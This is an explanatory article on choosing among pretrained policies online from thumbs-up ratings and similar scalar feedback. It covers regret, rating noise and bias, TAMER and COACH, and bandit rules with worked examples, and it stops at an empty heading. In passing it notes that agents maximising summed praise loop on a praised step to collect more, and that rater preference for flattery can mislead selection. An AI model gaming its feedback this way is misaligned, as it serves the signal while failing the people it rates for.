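# Choosing online among pretrained policies from scalar human feedback, and the risks of exploring

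## Choosing among finished policies when each trial returns one score

Online policy selection means deciding, while a system is in use, which of several trained policies it should run. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as a controller that turns a robot's joint angles into motor commands or a language model that turns a request into an answer. Developers often end up with several policies because changing the random seed, training method or settings produces a policy that behaves differently. They cannot tell beforehand which one users will prefer or which will perform best in its environment.

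Multi-armed bandit theory deals with this choice. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay out at different rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the field to medical trials designed to yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. In a classical A/B test, experimenters fix the size of each group before any results come in, whereas a bandit method uses the outcomes of completed trials to assign the next one. Seldin (2025) draws this contrast in *Machine Learning*, also with medical trials in mind.

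Take an assistant that answers written questions. Its developer has three finished policies, and after each answer the user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Policy | How it replies | Chance of a thumbs-up | Loss per trial against the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Briefly | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | At length, with reasons | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | With a clarifying question first | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The figures are invented, and the system does not have them. The three policies form the candidate pool. They are pretrained, meaning their training ended before the selection began. A trial is one run of one policy, which here is a single reply but for a robot may be an episode of a thousand steps. The thumbs-up or thumbs-down, recorded as 1 or 0, is scalar feedback because it gives one number for the trial.

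### The loop and the missing information

Selection then repeats the same few steps.

1. The system chooses a policy from the pool on the basis of the earlier scores.
2. It runs that policy for one trial.
3. It receives one number.
4. It updates the trial count and the average score of the policy that ran, and leaves the entries for the other policies as they were.
5. The next user arrives, and the system chooses again.

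*Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets up almost exactly this loop for robot and traffic-light controllers. Its score combines more information than a thumbs-up. The selection method receives only a single total, which is the task reward over a whole episode minus a penalty for every step at which the controller departs from what a supervising expert would have done.

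Feedback on only the policy that ran is called bandit feedback. Slivkins contrasts it with full feedback, using the example of an investor who buys one stock each morning and can see by evening how every other stock moved. If a user gives policy C a thumbs-down, the system does not receive the score that A or B would have earned for the same request. It also does not receive the reason, which may be a factual error or irritation at being asked a question, or the right answer, so it has nothing to imitate.

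The only way to learn how users rate B is therefore to run B. Running a policy to learn its value is exploration, and running the one that currently looks best is exploitation. Suppose the system tries each policy once and then stays with the leader. With probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 9 percent, A gets a thumbs-up while B and C both get a thumbs-down. The system then runs A from then on, and over 10,000 trials it gets about 1,000 fewer thumbs-up than it would by running B. Exploring too much also lowers the total, since each further trial of C yields 0.20 fewer thumbs-up on average than a trial of B.

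### Regret and simple regret

Regret puts a number on these losses. Write μ(a) for the average score that policy a would earn over very many trials, μ* for the highest such average in the pool, and a_t for the policy that the system runs in trial t. After T trials the regret, in Slivkins's definition, is

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

If the assistant runs each policy 100 times, its regret is 100 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20 = 30 thumbs-up. The formula uses the policies' averages rather than the scores received, so a lucky run of ratings does not lower the regret. Nobody can compute regret during a deployment, because the system does not have those averages. Regret is useful for analysing methods, because if a method's regret grows more slowly than T, its loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

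Simple regret ignores what happened during the trials and looks at the final choice alone. If the system ends by recommending policy â, then

$$r = \mu^{*} - \mu(\hat{a}).$$

After those 300 trials, A's observed average is still higher than B's about 7 percent of the time, so picking the policy with the higher average has an expected simple regret of roughly 0.007 thumbs-up per answer.

Whether to minimize cumulative regret or simple regret depends on whether bad trials harm the people involved. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares testing treatments for a severe disease with developing a skin cream. Patients in the disease trial are being treated while the treatments are tested, so each wrong treatment counts and the doctors should keep cumulative regret low. The cream's maker has a limited number of test rounds before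 the product goes on sale, and what matters is the formula it finally sells. An assistant that learns from its ordinary users is like the disease trial. If the developer instead hires raters for two weeks and then releases one policy to everyone, simple regret is the better measure, at least as long as bad answers don't harm the raters.

One might expect a method that is good at the first task to be good at the second. Bubeck and colleagues proved that there is a conflict. Suppose a method guarantees, for every set of success rates, that its regret grows no faster than some function ε(T), up to a constant. Then for any pool of three or more policies with 0-or-1 scores, all with different success rates and none with a rate of exactly 1, there is an ordering of the policies for which

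$$\mathbb{E}[r] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(T)},$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between the best policy and another, and D is a constant that depends on the pool. The assistant meets all of these conditions. The best methods for cumulative regret have ε(T) = log T, and the floor on their simple regret then falls only as a power of T. Dividing the trials equally makes simple regret fall exponentially. The cause is easy to see in the example: a method that protects its users soon runs A and C very rarely, and its estimates for them stay rough. This is a result about long runs, however. For small or moderate numbers of trials, the same authors found that methods built for low cumulative regret can also make the better final choice.

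A method can achieve small simple regret without showing that its choice meets any prescribed standard, which is why *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes the measure as unverifiable. A developer who must demonstrate before release that B is within 0.05 of the best policy needs a stronger guarantee, and will usually need more trials to get it.

### Why logged data often cannot settle the choice

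A developer would prefer to choose a policy before any user encounters a bad one, and will often have a log of past requests, replies and ratings. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate the ratings a different policy would receive. Suppose only A has served users so far. The old ratings are informative about B when B would have replied much as A did. But if C would have asked a question instead, the log contains no rating of such a question, so any estimate is an extrapolation from unlike cases.

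Longer trials widen the gap. After C asks its question, the user writes a reply that no user wrote to A, so C must then respond to a situation outside the log. A robot whose first steps differ slightly from the recorded ones may, fifty steps later, be in a posture that the data never covered. Because a policy's actions affect which situations turn up, a held-out set from one policy can be a poor test of another. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because a model's predictions don't change which examples turn up, so developers can test every model on the same held-out data.

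Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Active Offline Policy Selection* that off-policy estimates were not yet precise enough to decide which policy to deploy. They described the estimates as weak for policies that behave very differently from the one that collected the data. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, still judge such estimates generally too unreliable for that decision. Both groups still use the logged data, and Konyushkova and colleagues use it to give the online trials a better starting point.

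Li and colleagues show experimentally how large the problem is in small pools. For each of four simulated tasks, they trained five policies from logged data and compared three ways of choosing one: taking the policy with the highest value estimate from its offline training, picking at random, and using scores from online trials.

| Task | Highest offline estimate | Random pick | Selection from trials | Best of the five |
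|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hopper (robot) | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Walker2d (robot) | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Traffic lights | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Selection from trials came close to the best policy within about 100 trials on every task. The offline estimate did nearly as well on two of the tasks and worse than a random pick on the other two. Part of that failure occurred because the offline estimates covered only task reward, and the logs did not record the expert's preferences. On HalfCheetah, the policy with the highest offline estimate earned more task reward than the best candidate (8,682 against 8,292). It still lost because the expert disagreed with it at 554 of 1,000 steps, compared with 59 for the best candidate. The "human expert" was itself a trained policy that gives the same verdict every time, so 100 trials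 is an optimistic figure for people.

### Selecting is different from training

Selection changes how often the system runs each policy, but not the policies themselves. After ten thousand ratings, A, B and C reply just as they would have on the first day. The assistant can therefore do no better than its best candidate. Even if some other way of answering would please nine users in ten, the assistant cannot exceed policy B's 0.70.

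Enlarging the pool, the obvious remedy, also makes it more likely that a poor policy will look good by chance. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each, where one of the poor archers will probably hit the bull's-eye if there are enough of them. If twenty policies each please half of the users, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one gets three thumbs-up in its first three trials. A single policy as good as B does so only about a third of the time. Extra candidates help if they are good and different from one another; otherwise they mostly use up trials.

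Training on feedback changes the policy, so it can end up better than any of the original candidates. Li and colleagues took the worst of their traffic-light policies, let the expert replace its actions wherever the two disagreed, and trained it on the replacements. After 100 rounds it earned more task reward than the best unmodified candidate (928 against 913) and had fewer disagreements with the expert (147 against 270). However, the expert supplied the right action each time, which is far more information than a score, and some of the gain may come from the expert's interventions during the runs.

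Training also breaks the standard bandit methods' assumption that each candidate's average score stays fixed. Bozkurt and colleagues found that a policy's value may rise, stall or fall during further training, so the best policy now may not be the best at the end. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025) reports an experiment in which the selector had to divide its trials among five robot controllers that were still learning at different speeds. UCB, a standard bandit rule, did best early on and then levelled off, because it kept choosing a controller that led at the start and was slow to switch when others improved. Finished policies avoid this problem, provided that the users and the environment also stay much the same. Li and colleagues assume that they do, and note that a changing expert or environment may call for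 other methods.

### A score for one trial, or a comparison of two

A thumbs-up rates one reply by itself. The developer could also show the user two replies to the same request and ask which is better. Seldin calls this dueling bandit feedback and says that search systems use it because people are much better at stating relative preferences than absolute values. Some tasks produce comparisons without anyone being asked. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives the example of running several algorithms in parallel on one problem and stopping when the first one finishes, which shows which algorithm was fastest but not how long the others would have taken.

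A direct comparison requires two policies to act on the same case. This is easy for written replies, though the user has twice as much to read, but rarely possible for traffic lights, because a junction cannot run two policies at once. A comparison also doesn't show how good either policy is, since a user who prefers A's reply to C's may have found both useless. An average score of 0.60 over many separate trials can be checked against a required standard, but it is informative only to the extent that a thumbs-up means roughly the same thing from different users.

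## The information in a human rating

A thumbs-down may reflect a strict user, a dislike of long replies or a slip of the thumb as well as a bad answer. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, describe a widely used model in which a rating is the true value plus the rater's bias plus random noise. If the rater's personal scale gets terms of its own, the rating y that user u gives to policy a is

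$$y = c_u + k_u\,v(a) + b(a) + \varepsilon.$$

The true value v(a) is how good the policy is for the people affected. The offset c_u is high for a generous user, and k_u is large for a user who spreads ratings across the whole scale. The bias b(a) raises or lowers a policy's ratings for reasons unrelated to its value, as when users mistake length for care. The noise ε averages zero and accounts for the same person rating the same reply differently on another day.

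### What more ratings can and cannot remove

Suppose the assistant assigns users to policies A and B at random. After many ratings, the difference between the two averages settles at

$$\bar{k}\,[v(B)-v(A)] + b(B)-b(A),$$

where k̄ is the average of k_u over users. The offsets cancel because both policies meet the same mix of strict and generous people, and the noise averages out. This takes a fair number of ratings even in the simple example. With thumbs-up rates of 0.60 and 0.70, the assistant needs about 173 ratings of each policy before the averages are in the right order 97.5 percent of the time.

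Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias. If users overrate brevity by enough, further ratings only increase the system's confidence that A is better than B. A preference for flattery would have the same effect.

The offsets cancel only while the policies share the same mix of users. A bandit method doesn't guarantee this, because it moves trials towards the leading policy as scores come in. If A served mostly the enthusiasts who signed up in the first week and B served mostly people who came later, part of the difference between their average scores is due to the difference in users.

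### Experiments with noisy, coarse and skewed ratings

In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) estimated the noise in human ratings from 7,200 translated sentences, each scored out of 100 by several paid online workers. The workers mostly agreed about very good and very bad translations, but a translation that averaged 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. According to their fitted curve, ranking two translations that average 45 and 55 correctly with 97.5 percent reliability takes about 67 scores for each, while translations that average 85 and 95 need only about five each.

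They then trained a translation model on simulated ratings. The undistorted rating was BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a reference, and they distorted it in three ways, one at a time.

- **Coarse scales.** Rounding the score to six or more levels cost nothing. With only two levels, like a thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the model still improved by at least a point of BLEU.
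- **Noise.** A fifth of the variance found in the human scores did no harm. The full human variance cut the improvement by about 30 percent, and noise was the most damaging of the three.
- **Skew.** Raters who were consistently harsh or generous left at least 90 percent of the improvement in most settings. Extreme harshness, which turned a score of 0.3 into less than 0.01, cut it by up to 35 percent.

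Selection needs less information from the ratings than training does, because it only has to put a few averages in the right order. *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback* (Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh, 2020) applied similar distortions to a choice among eight pretrained German-to-English systems and found little overall effect. When UCB chose the system, the translations scored between 50.1 and 51.0 BLEU under all four kinds of simulated feedback. With a rule that also used features of the sentence, the score fell from 48.9 to 45.2 when the ratings came from a harsh critic.

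The wide spread in quality among the systems probably explains much of that tolerance. On patents, the best of the eight scored 62.3 BLEU and the worst 8.4, so even poor ratings could separate them. Policies A, B and C are much closer together. Oddly, UCB with five-point ratings scored 33.8 in the main test on mixed texts and 50.2 in this one, so something besides the ratings must have differed between the two tests.

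Real feedback can be worse than the feedback in any of these simulations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites translation logs from an e-commerce site, where noise may have prevented learning altogether. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated noise depends only on a translation's average score, while real noise probably also depends on the sentence.

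### Late ratings, silence and changing wishes

People react roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). The robot in that study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time the trainer pressed a button. The program therefore assigns the feedback to an earlier step and spreads some of it over the steps before that. The problem is smaller when the system chooses whole policies, because a late rating still belongs to a known trial. The system must still record which policy it used in that trial, and it may have to make many more choices before the rating arrives.

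Most users never rate anything. If one user in fifty does, 173 ratings of each policy take 8,650 trials of each. Missing ratings also distort the averages when the chance of leaving one depends on the policy. Suppose a tenth of A's users leave a rating, whether they were pleased or not. A tenth of B's displeased users also leave one, but only a twentieth of its pleased users do, because they have just read a long answer. A's ratings are then 60 percent positive and B's only 54 percent, although B pleases more people. Counting a missing rating as zero doesn't help, because A still gets more thumbs-up per reply (0.060 against 0.035). It would help to pick some users at random and try hard to get a rating from nearly all of them.

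Users' preferences also change. Suppose policy A has averaged 0.60 over 300 ratings when users start to prefer shorter replies, and its new ratings average 0.80. Its overall average won't pass policy B's 0.70 until A has run another 300 times, and a system that now favours B will rarely run A. Some selection rules give old ratings less weight for this reason. A change in the mix of requests can look the same as a change in preferences, since a policy's average falls if users begin to ask for things it does badly.

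### Ratings that depend on earlier behaviour

A user whose wishes stay the same may still rate the same behaviour differently depending on what came before it. Researchers encountered this problem when they let people train robots and software agents by rating their behaviour.

In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone published in 2009, a trainer watches an agent and sends positive or negative numbers as it acts. The agent learns to predict the number the trainer would give for each action in each situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER treats each number as a judgment of what the agent has just done, and does not add up future feedback as ordinary reinforcement learning adds up reward. Agents that add up praise this way often fall into loops, repeating a praised step to collect more. TAMER also assumes that the trainer's judgment doesn't depend on how the agent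 has been behaving overall.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested that assumption by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding certain cells. The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route. The workers scored each step on a slider from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the scores for the first step of that round.

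| Earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the step if the dog had previously behaved badly and to punish the same step otherwise. The experiment covers one step of one simple task, and the workers had been told beforehand what to think of the dog, but the switch between reward and punishment is hard to explain if each action has a fixed score.

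The authors' explanation is that people rate an action by how much it improves on the learner's usual behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a name for that quantity, the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the total reward expected if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy π, and V is the total expected if it follows π from the start. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the second has an advantage of about +1 while the agent nearly always picks the first, but about −1 once it nearly always picks the third. An action's advantage moves towards zero as the agent comes to pick it nearly every time. This may be why trainers give less feedback as learning goes on, although they may also get tired.

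COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the trainer's number in place of an estimated advantage, so positive feedback makes the recent action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. They prove that COACH reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage. They also used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, and report a case in which TAMER unlearned a behaviour because the trainer had stopped praising it.

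*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to the harder setting of learning from raw images in Minecraft. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) still cites the experiment with good, average and bad behaviour for the claim about people.

If users rate an assistant in this way, a system that relies on running averages can switch to a worse policy. For example, users accustomed to policy C might give A an average of +0.10 in a short test, then give B +0.20 when it replaces C. Within a few weeks they are used to B and rate it at zero. Once more than half of B's ratings date from after that point, its average drops below 0.10 and the system switches to A, which is worse. The system can avoid this by continuing to send a few randomly chosen users to each policy and comparing only ratings from the same period. Users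 accustomed to B would then rate B at zero and A at −0.10, which ranks the two correctly.

### Ratings against comparisons

Comparing two replies directly removes the personal offset, because a generous user is generous to both. Whether it also removes noise and bias has to be tested. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) examines whether translation systems can learn from real people as they had from simulated ratings, and concludes that success depends on the reliability of the feedback. The 2020 paper on real-world feedback raises the question of whether people give five-point ratings or pairwise judgments more reliably. It notes that researchers had promoted pairwise judgments for summarization and language modelling without evaluating their reliability.

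Ji and colleagues analyzed the question mathematically for a system that learns from a log of ratings or comparisons. They assumed that bias can distort the rating scale but not the order of the answers, so a better answer always gets a higher average rating. Without this assumption, no number of ratings could identify the best answer.

In the main example, true values run from 0 to 1 and the average rating is the square of the true value. Two poor answers worth 0.1 and 0.2 then have average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. At a given level of noise, telling them apart takes about eleven times as many ratings as it would if the average rating equaled the true value. In the worst case, the loss from choosing the wrong answer shrinks with the fourth root of the number of ratings, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. With comparisons, the loss shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes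 four times as many.

This advantage rests on an assumption that the comparisons are free of bias. The standard model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce, gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 0 as

$$P = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}},$$

where r₁ and r₀ are the true values. When Ji and colleagues replaced these with the biased values behind the ratings, the advantage disappeared. In a simple choice between two actions, ratings then needed fewer samples than comparisons unless the rating noise was very large.

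The second result also depends on the model. With values between 0 and 1, the formula implies that a person shown the best possible answer beside the worst possible one picks the best only 73 percent of the time. For values of 0.60 and 0.70, the figure is 52.5 percent, and it would take about 1,500 comparisons to establish which is better, compared with about 350 thumbs ratings. People who can tell answers apart better than the formula implies would need far fewer comparisons.

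Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that people are probably less biased when they compare replies than when they rate them. That is plausible, but comparisons may have succeeded for other reasons, and their paper doesn't measure the bias. A developer could measure it by collecting ratings and comparisons for the same sample of replies and checking both against a careful expert assessment.

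### Picking a measure that can tell policies apart

Sometimes the developer can use an observed outcome in place of a rating. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues studied an online tutor that offers help after a wrong answer, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or a list of definitions. The tutor first chose the help at random. The researchers then evaluated about 43,000 pieces of help on some 10,000 questions, each with at least 100 observations.

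The tutor's designers wanted students to learn and to stay engaged, neither of which the software can observe directly. The substitutes computed from its data included whether the student's second attempt was correct, an estimate of the student's ability over the whole session, and whether the student completed the session by getting ten answers right. The table gives averages for the biology course. The "students needed" column is a rough estimate, calculated from the two columns before it, of how many students it takes to rank the best piece of help above the worst with 97.5 percent probability.

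| Outcome | Gap between best and worst help | Variance | Students needed per piece of help | Questions with a detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt correct | 0.230 | 0.221 | 32 | 83.2% |
| Estimated ability | 0.302 | 3.621 | 305 | 13.3% |
| Session completed | 0.042 | 0.084 | 366 | 9.6% |

Ability and session completion were too noisy to use for choosing the help for most questions. Rankings of the help from one part of the data often did not hold in another, even with hundreds of students for each item. Choosing by the second attempt usually worked better, and on average it also improved the other two outcomes. An earlier experiment by another group had only 6.5 observations per piece of help and did barely better than chance.

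But the second attempt is a narrow measure, because showing the first letter of the answer makes the next try easier whether or not the student learns anything. The study therefore used a combined score, with a weight of 0.4 on the second attempt and 0.6 on estimated ability. For each question, it compared the help that did best on the combined score with the help that did best on the second attempt. It chose the first only if a statistical test showed that its combined score was significantly better, and otherwise chose the second.

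In a live test with more than 166,000 sessions, this policy did better than randomly chosen help in all six courses. In biology, correct second attempts rose from 58.5 to 68.3 percent and completed sessions from 67.6 to 71.2 percent. In physics, the gains in ability and completion were within the margin of error. Beating random help is a modest standard, and the test did not compare the policy with a teacher's own choice.

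The study's only rating in the ordinary sense was students' confidence, which they reported at the end of a session on a three-point scale. It had very low correlations with every other measure. The authors suggest this may be because the tutor gives harder questions to stronger students, who may then feel no more confident than weaker ones.

### When to ask

Requests for ratings annoy people, and each one uses up some of the developer's budget if that budget is fixed. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, propose asking for help only when the system is undecided. They measure indecision by the entropy of its choice probabilities,

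$$H(\pi) = -\sum_{a}\pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

and the system asks when H exceeds a threshold. An assistant that would choose A, B and C with equal probability has an entropy of 1.10. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.64, and with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.11. At a threshold of 0.5 the assistant would ask in the first two cases but not in the third.

The tests used a simulated expert instead of people, and three public datasets in which each item has several correct labels. The learner picked a label and always found out whether it was correct. In undecided cases it also heard from the expert, who was right with a set probability. The expert either recommended a label, which the learner always accepted, or penalised a label it would not have recommended. The method had lower regret than a simulated version of TAMER and another baseline, and it consulted the expert in fewer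 than 30 percent of training steps. However, the reported results use the best threshold found in a search and the best level of expert accuracy, which favours the method, and a live system can't try out many thresholds on its users first.

More accurate experts did not always reduce regret. On one dataset, a learner that received penalties had a regret of 101 with an expert who was right 20 percent of the time and 140 with one who was right 80 percent of the time. The paper's proposed explanation is that poor advice made the learner try more options, which would suggest that it explored too little on its own.

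The rule has a further weakness for an assistant that learns only from ratings, because entropy measures how evenly the system spreads its choices, not how much it has learned about them. After an unlucky start, the assistant may run A almost every time. Its entropy is then close to zero, so it stops asking, even though a few ratings of B would correct it. If two policies are equally good, the entropy may stay high, and the assistant will keep asking users to settle a choice that makes no difference to them. Under a better rule, the assistant would ask only when another rating could plausibly change which policy it runs and the change would be worth the interruption.

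## Selection rules for a small pool of policies

Suppose the assistant has now collected 100 ratings. Users gave policy A 24 thumbs-up in 40 trials, policy B 20 in 35 and policy C 11 in 25. The averages are 0.60, 0.57 and 0.44. B has the highest true rate in the pool, 0.70, but ranks second because of bad luck.

A system that always ran the current leader would run A next and might never switch. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the failure of this greedy strategy to motivate deliberate exploration, and each rule below is a different way of exploring.

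### Epsilon-greedy

Epsilon-greedy picks a policy at random from the whole pool with probability ε and otherwise runs the one with the highest average. If ε is 0.1, the next trial has a 93.3 percent chance of going to A and a 3.3 percent chance each of going to B and C, even though C looks much worse than B.

With a constant ε, the system keeps losing thumbs-up to exploration however much it has already learned. In the example, a random trial loses 0.10 thumbs-up on average, so exploration alone loses about 100 in every 10,000 trials. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that a linear bound is the best that a constant ε allows.

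The usual remedy is to shrink ε over time. With K policies, Slivkins sets ε at trial t to $t^{-1/3}(K\ln t)^{1/3}$, which keeps regret to the order of $T^{2/3}(K\ln T)^{1/3}$. With three policies, the chance of exploring is still 14 percent at trial 10,000 and 3.5 percent at trial one million. *Online Learning* (2018) describes a faster schedule with logarithmic regret, but it requires a lower bound on the smallest gap between the best policy and any other, which developers seldom have. The schedule may matter little in practice. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* keeps ε fixed in its experiments because an earlier study had found no practical advantage in shrinking it.

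### UCB and the size of its bonus

UCB explores where the evidence is thin. It gives each policy an index, the average score plus an allowance for uncertainty, and runs the policy with the highest index. In the standard version, UCB1, the index after t trials is

$$\bar{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}},$$

where n(a) is the number of times policy a has run. A policy can have a high index because it has scored well or because it has run rarely, and Slivkins points out that either is a good reason to try it.

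| Policy | Average | UCB1 bonus | UCB1 index | Index with bonus √(1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.480 | 1.080 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.571 | 0.513 | 1.084 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.440 | 0.607 | 1.047 | 0.64 |

UCB1 runs B. If the user presses thumbs-up, B's index rises to 1.090 and B runs again. If the user presses thumbs-down, the index falls to 1.062 and A runs next.

The last column uses the smaller bonus that Li and colleagues chose for their robot and traffic-light controllers, which makes the system run A. This bonus wastes fewer trials, but it lacks the logarithm, so a policy's index never rises while the system is running other policies. Suppose B's first three ratings are all thumbs-down, which happens 2.7 percent of the time. B's index is then 0.577, while A's falls towards 0.60, so the system will probably never run B again. Under UCB1, B's bonus would keep growing with t, and the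 system would soon run B again.

The bonus should also match the spread of the scores. The 2 in UCB1 suits scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses UCB1 to choose which old policy a simulated robot should reuse while it learns a new navigation task. The rewards varied so little that the paper replaces the 2 with 0.0049, which makes the bonus about twenty times smaller, but that value was picked to suit the experiment. It is safer to set the bonus from the observed variance of each policy's scores, as one of the robot studies below does.

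### Successive elimination

Successive elimination runs all the remaining policies equally often and drops any whose scores show that it cannot be the best. Each policy's interval is its average score plus or minus $\sqrt{2\ln T/n(a)}$, and a policy leaves the pool when the top of its interval lies below the bottom of another's. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a variant that tries every policy m times, drops the clearly poor ones, tries the rest 4m times, and so on.

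After 100 trials, the intervals are too wide to drop any policy. If the developer plans for 10,000 trials and the averages match their true values, elimination drops C after 1,842 trials of each policy. Dropping A would take 7,368 trials of each, so A is still in the pool when the 10,000 trials run out. The regret is then about 780 thumbs-up, compared with 1,000 for taking turns throughout. The same calculation gives a regret of about 150 for UCB1, because it gradually tries A and C less often without first requiring proof that they are worse. Elimination is easy to audit, though, because the developer can say when each policy was dropped and on what evidence.

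### Thompson sampling with Beta beliefs

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each policy's true rate of thumbs-up. The usual choice for 0-or-1 scores is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters. Both start at 1, so every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A thumbs-up adds 1 to the first parameter and a thumbs-down adds 1 to the second. The distributions are now Beta(25, 17) for A, Beta(21, 16) for B and Beta(12, 15) for C.

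For the next trial, the system draws one value from each distribution and runs the policy with the highest draw. It has about a 57 percent chance of choosing A, 38 percent for B and 5 percent for C. These are also the current probabilities that each policy is the best, given the starting beliefs. Exploration therefore decreases as evidence accumulates, without the need to set an exploration schedule or bonus.

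Thompson sampling's randomness helps when ratings are delayed. If a thousand users arrive before the next rating, UCB1 runs B for all of them, while Thompson sampling spreads them across the three policies in roughly the proportions above.

A common adjustment for scores between 0 and 1 is to add the score r to the Beta distribution's first parameter and 1 − r to its second. The resulting distribution is about as wide as it should be for scores that are always 0 or 1, so the system explores too much if the real scores vary much less than that.

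### Exp3 for scores that may change arbitrarily

The rules so far assume that each policy's scores come from a fixed distribution. Exp3 instead allows any sequence of scores between 0 and 1, even one picked by an opponent to mislead the system. A deterministic rule such as UCB fails in this setting because an opponent who knows the rule can work out which policy will run next and give it a zero, so Exp3 always chooses at random.

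Each policy has a weight w(a), which starts at 1, and the chance of running it is

$$p(a) = (1-\eta)\,\frac{w(a)}{\sum_b w(b)} + \frac{\eta}{K},$$

where η is a small constant that guarantees every policy some trials. If policy a runs and scores x, the system multiplies its weight by $\exp\!\big(\eta x/(K\,p(a))\big)$ and leaves the other weights alone. Dividing by p(a) makes up for missing feedback: a policy that runs one time in ten gets ten times the credit when it does run, so on average each policy receives the credit it would have earned by running every time.

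With η at 0.1 and equal weights, a thumbs-up for A raises its chance of running from 33.3 to 35.4 percent, while a thumbs-down leaves the probabilities unchanged. The 100 ratings in the example are not enough to work out Exp3's next choice, because the weights also depend on the order of the trials and the probabilities at each trial.

Exp3's regret relative to the best single policy in hindsight is at most about $2.63\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, or roughly 480 thumbs-up for three policies and 10,000 trials. If A is best for the first month and B for the second, Exp3 is compared only with whichever did better over the two months together. The guarantee also assumes that earlier choices don't affect the score each policy would receive at each trial, so it can fail for a robot whose earlier actions determine the situations it meets later.

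### What the guarantees amount to

| Rule | Assumption about the scores | Regret grows no faster than, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed ε | Fixed average for each policy | T |
| Epsilon-greedy, shrinking ε | Fixed averages, scores in [0, 1] | T^(2/3) (K ln T)^(1/3) |
| Successive elimination and UCB1 | Independent scores in [0, 1], fixed averages | √(KT ln T), and also ln T × the sum of 1/Δ |
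| Thompson sampling (Beta) | Independent 0-or-1 scores, fixed rates | The same two bounds |
| Exp3 | Any sequence in [0, 1] | √(KT ln K), against the best single policy |

Δ is the gap between a policy's average and the best policy's average, and the sum runs over the policies that are not the best. Every rule in the table ranks policies by their overall record and ignores what the user has asked for. Linear UCB instead scores each policy using features of the request.

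The logarithmic bound for UCB takes only a few lines. Suppose every average lies within its allowance r of the truth, which holds with high probability when r is $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$. The best policy's index is then at least μ*. A worse policy a runs only if its index is at least as high, and its index is at most μ(a) + 2r. So whenever a runs, its gap Δ is at most 2r, and rearranging gives

$$n(a) \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^{2}}.$$

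For 10,000 trials, this allows up to 7,368 trials of A and 1,842 of C, for a regret of up to 1,105. Taking turns among the three policies would lose only 1,000, so the guarantee is not useful for this assistant at 10,000 trials, even though the method probably loses only about 150. At a million trials, the bound is about 1,660, while taking turns loses 100,000.

No rule can do much better in the worst case. Slivkins proves that every bandit method has expected regret of at least order √(KT) on some set of success rates. The proof uses pools in which one policy is better than the rest by an amount too small to detect in the time available.

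### The price of small gaps

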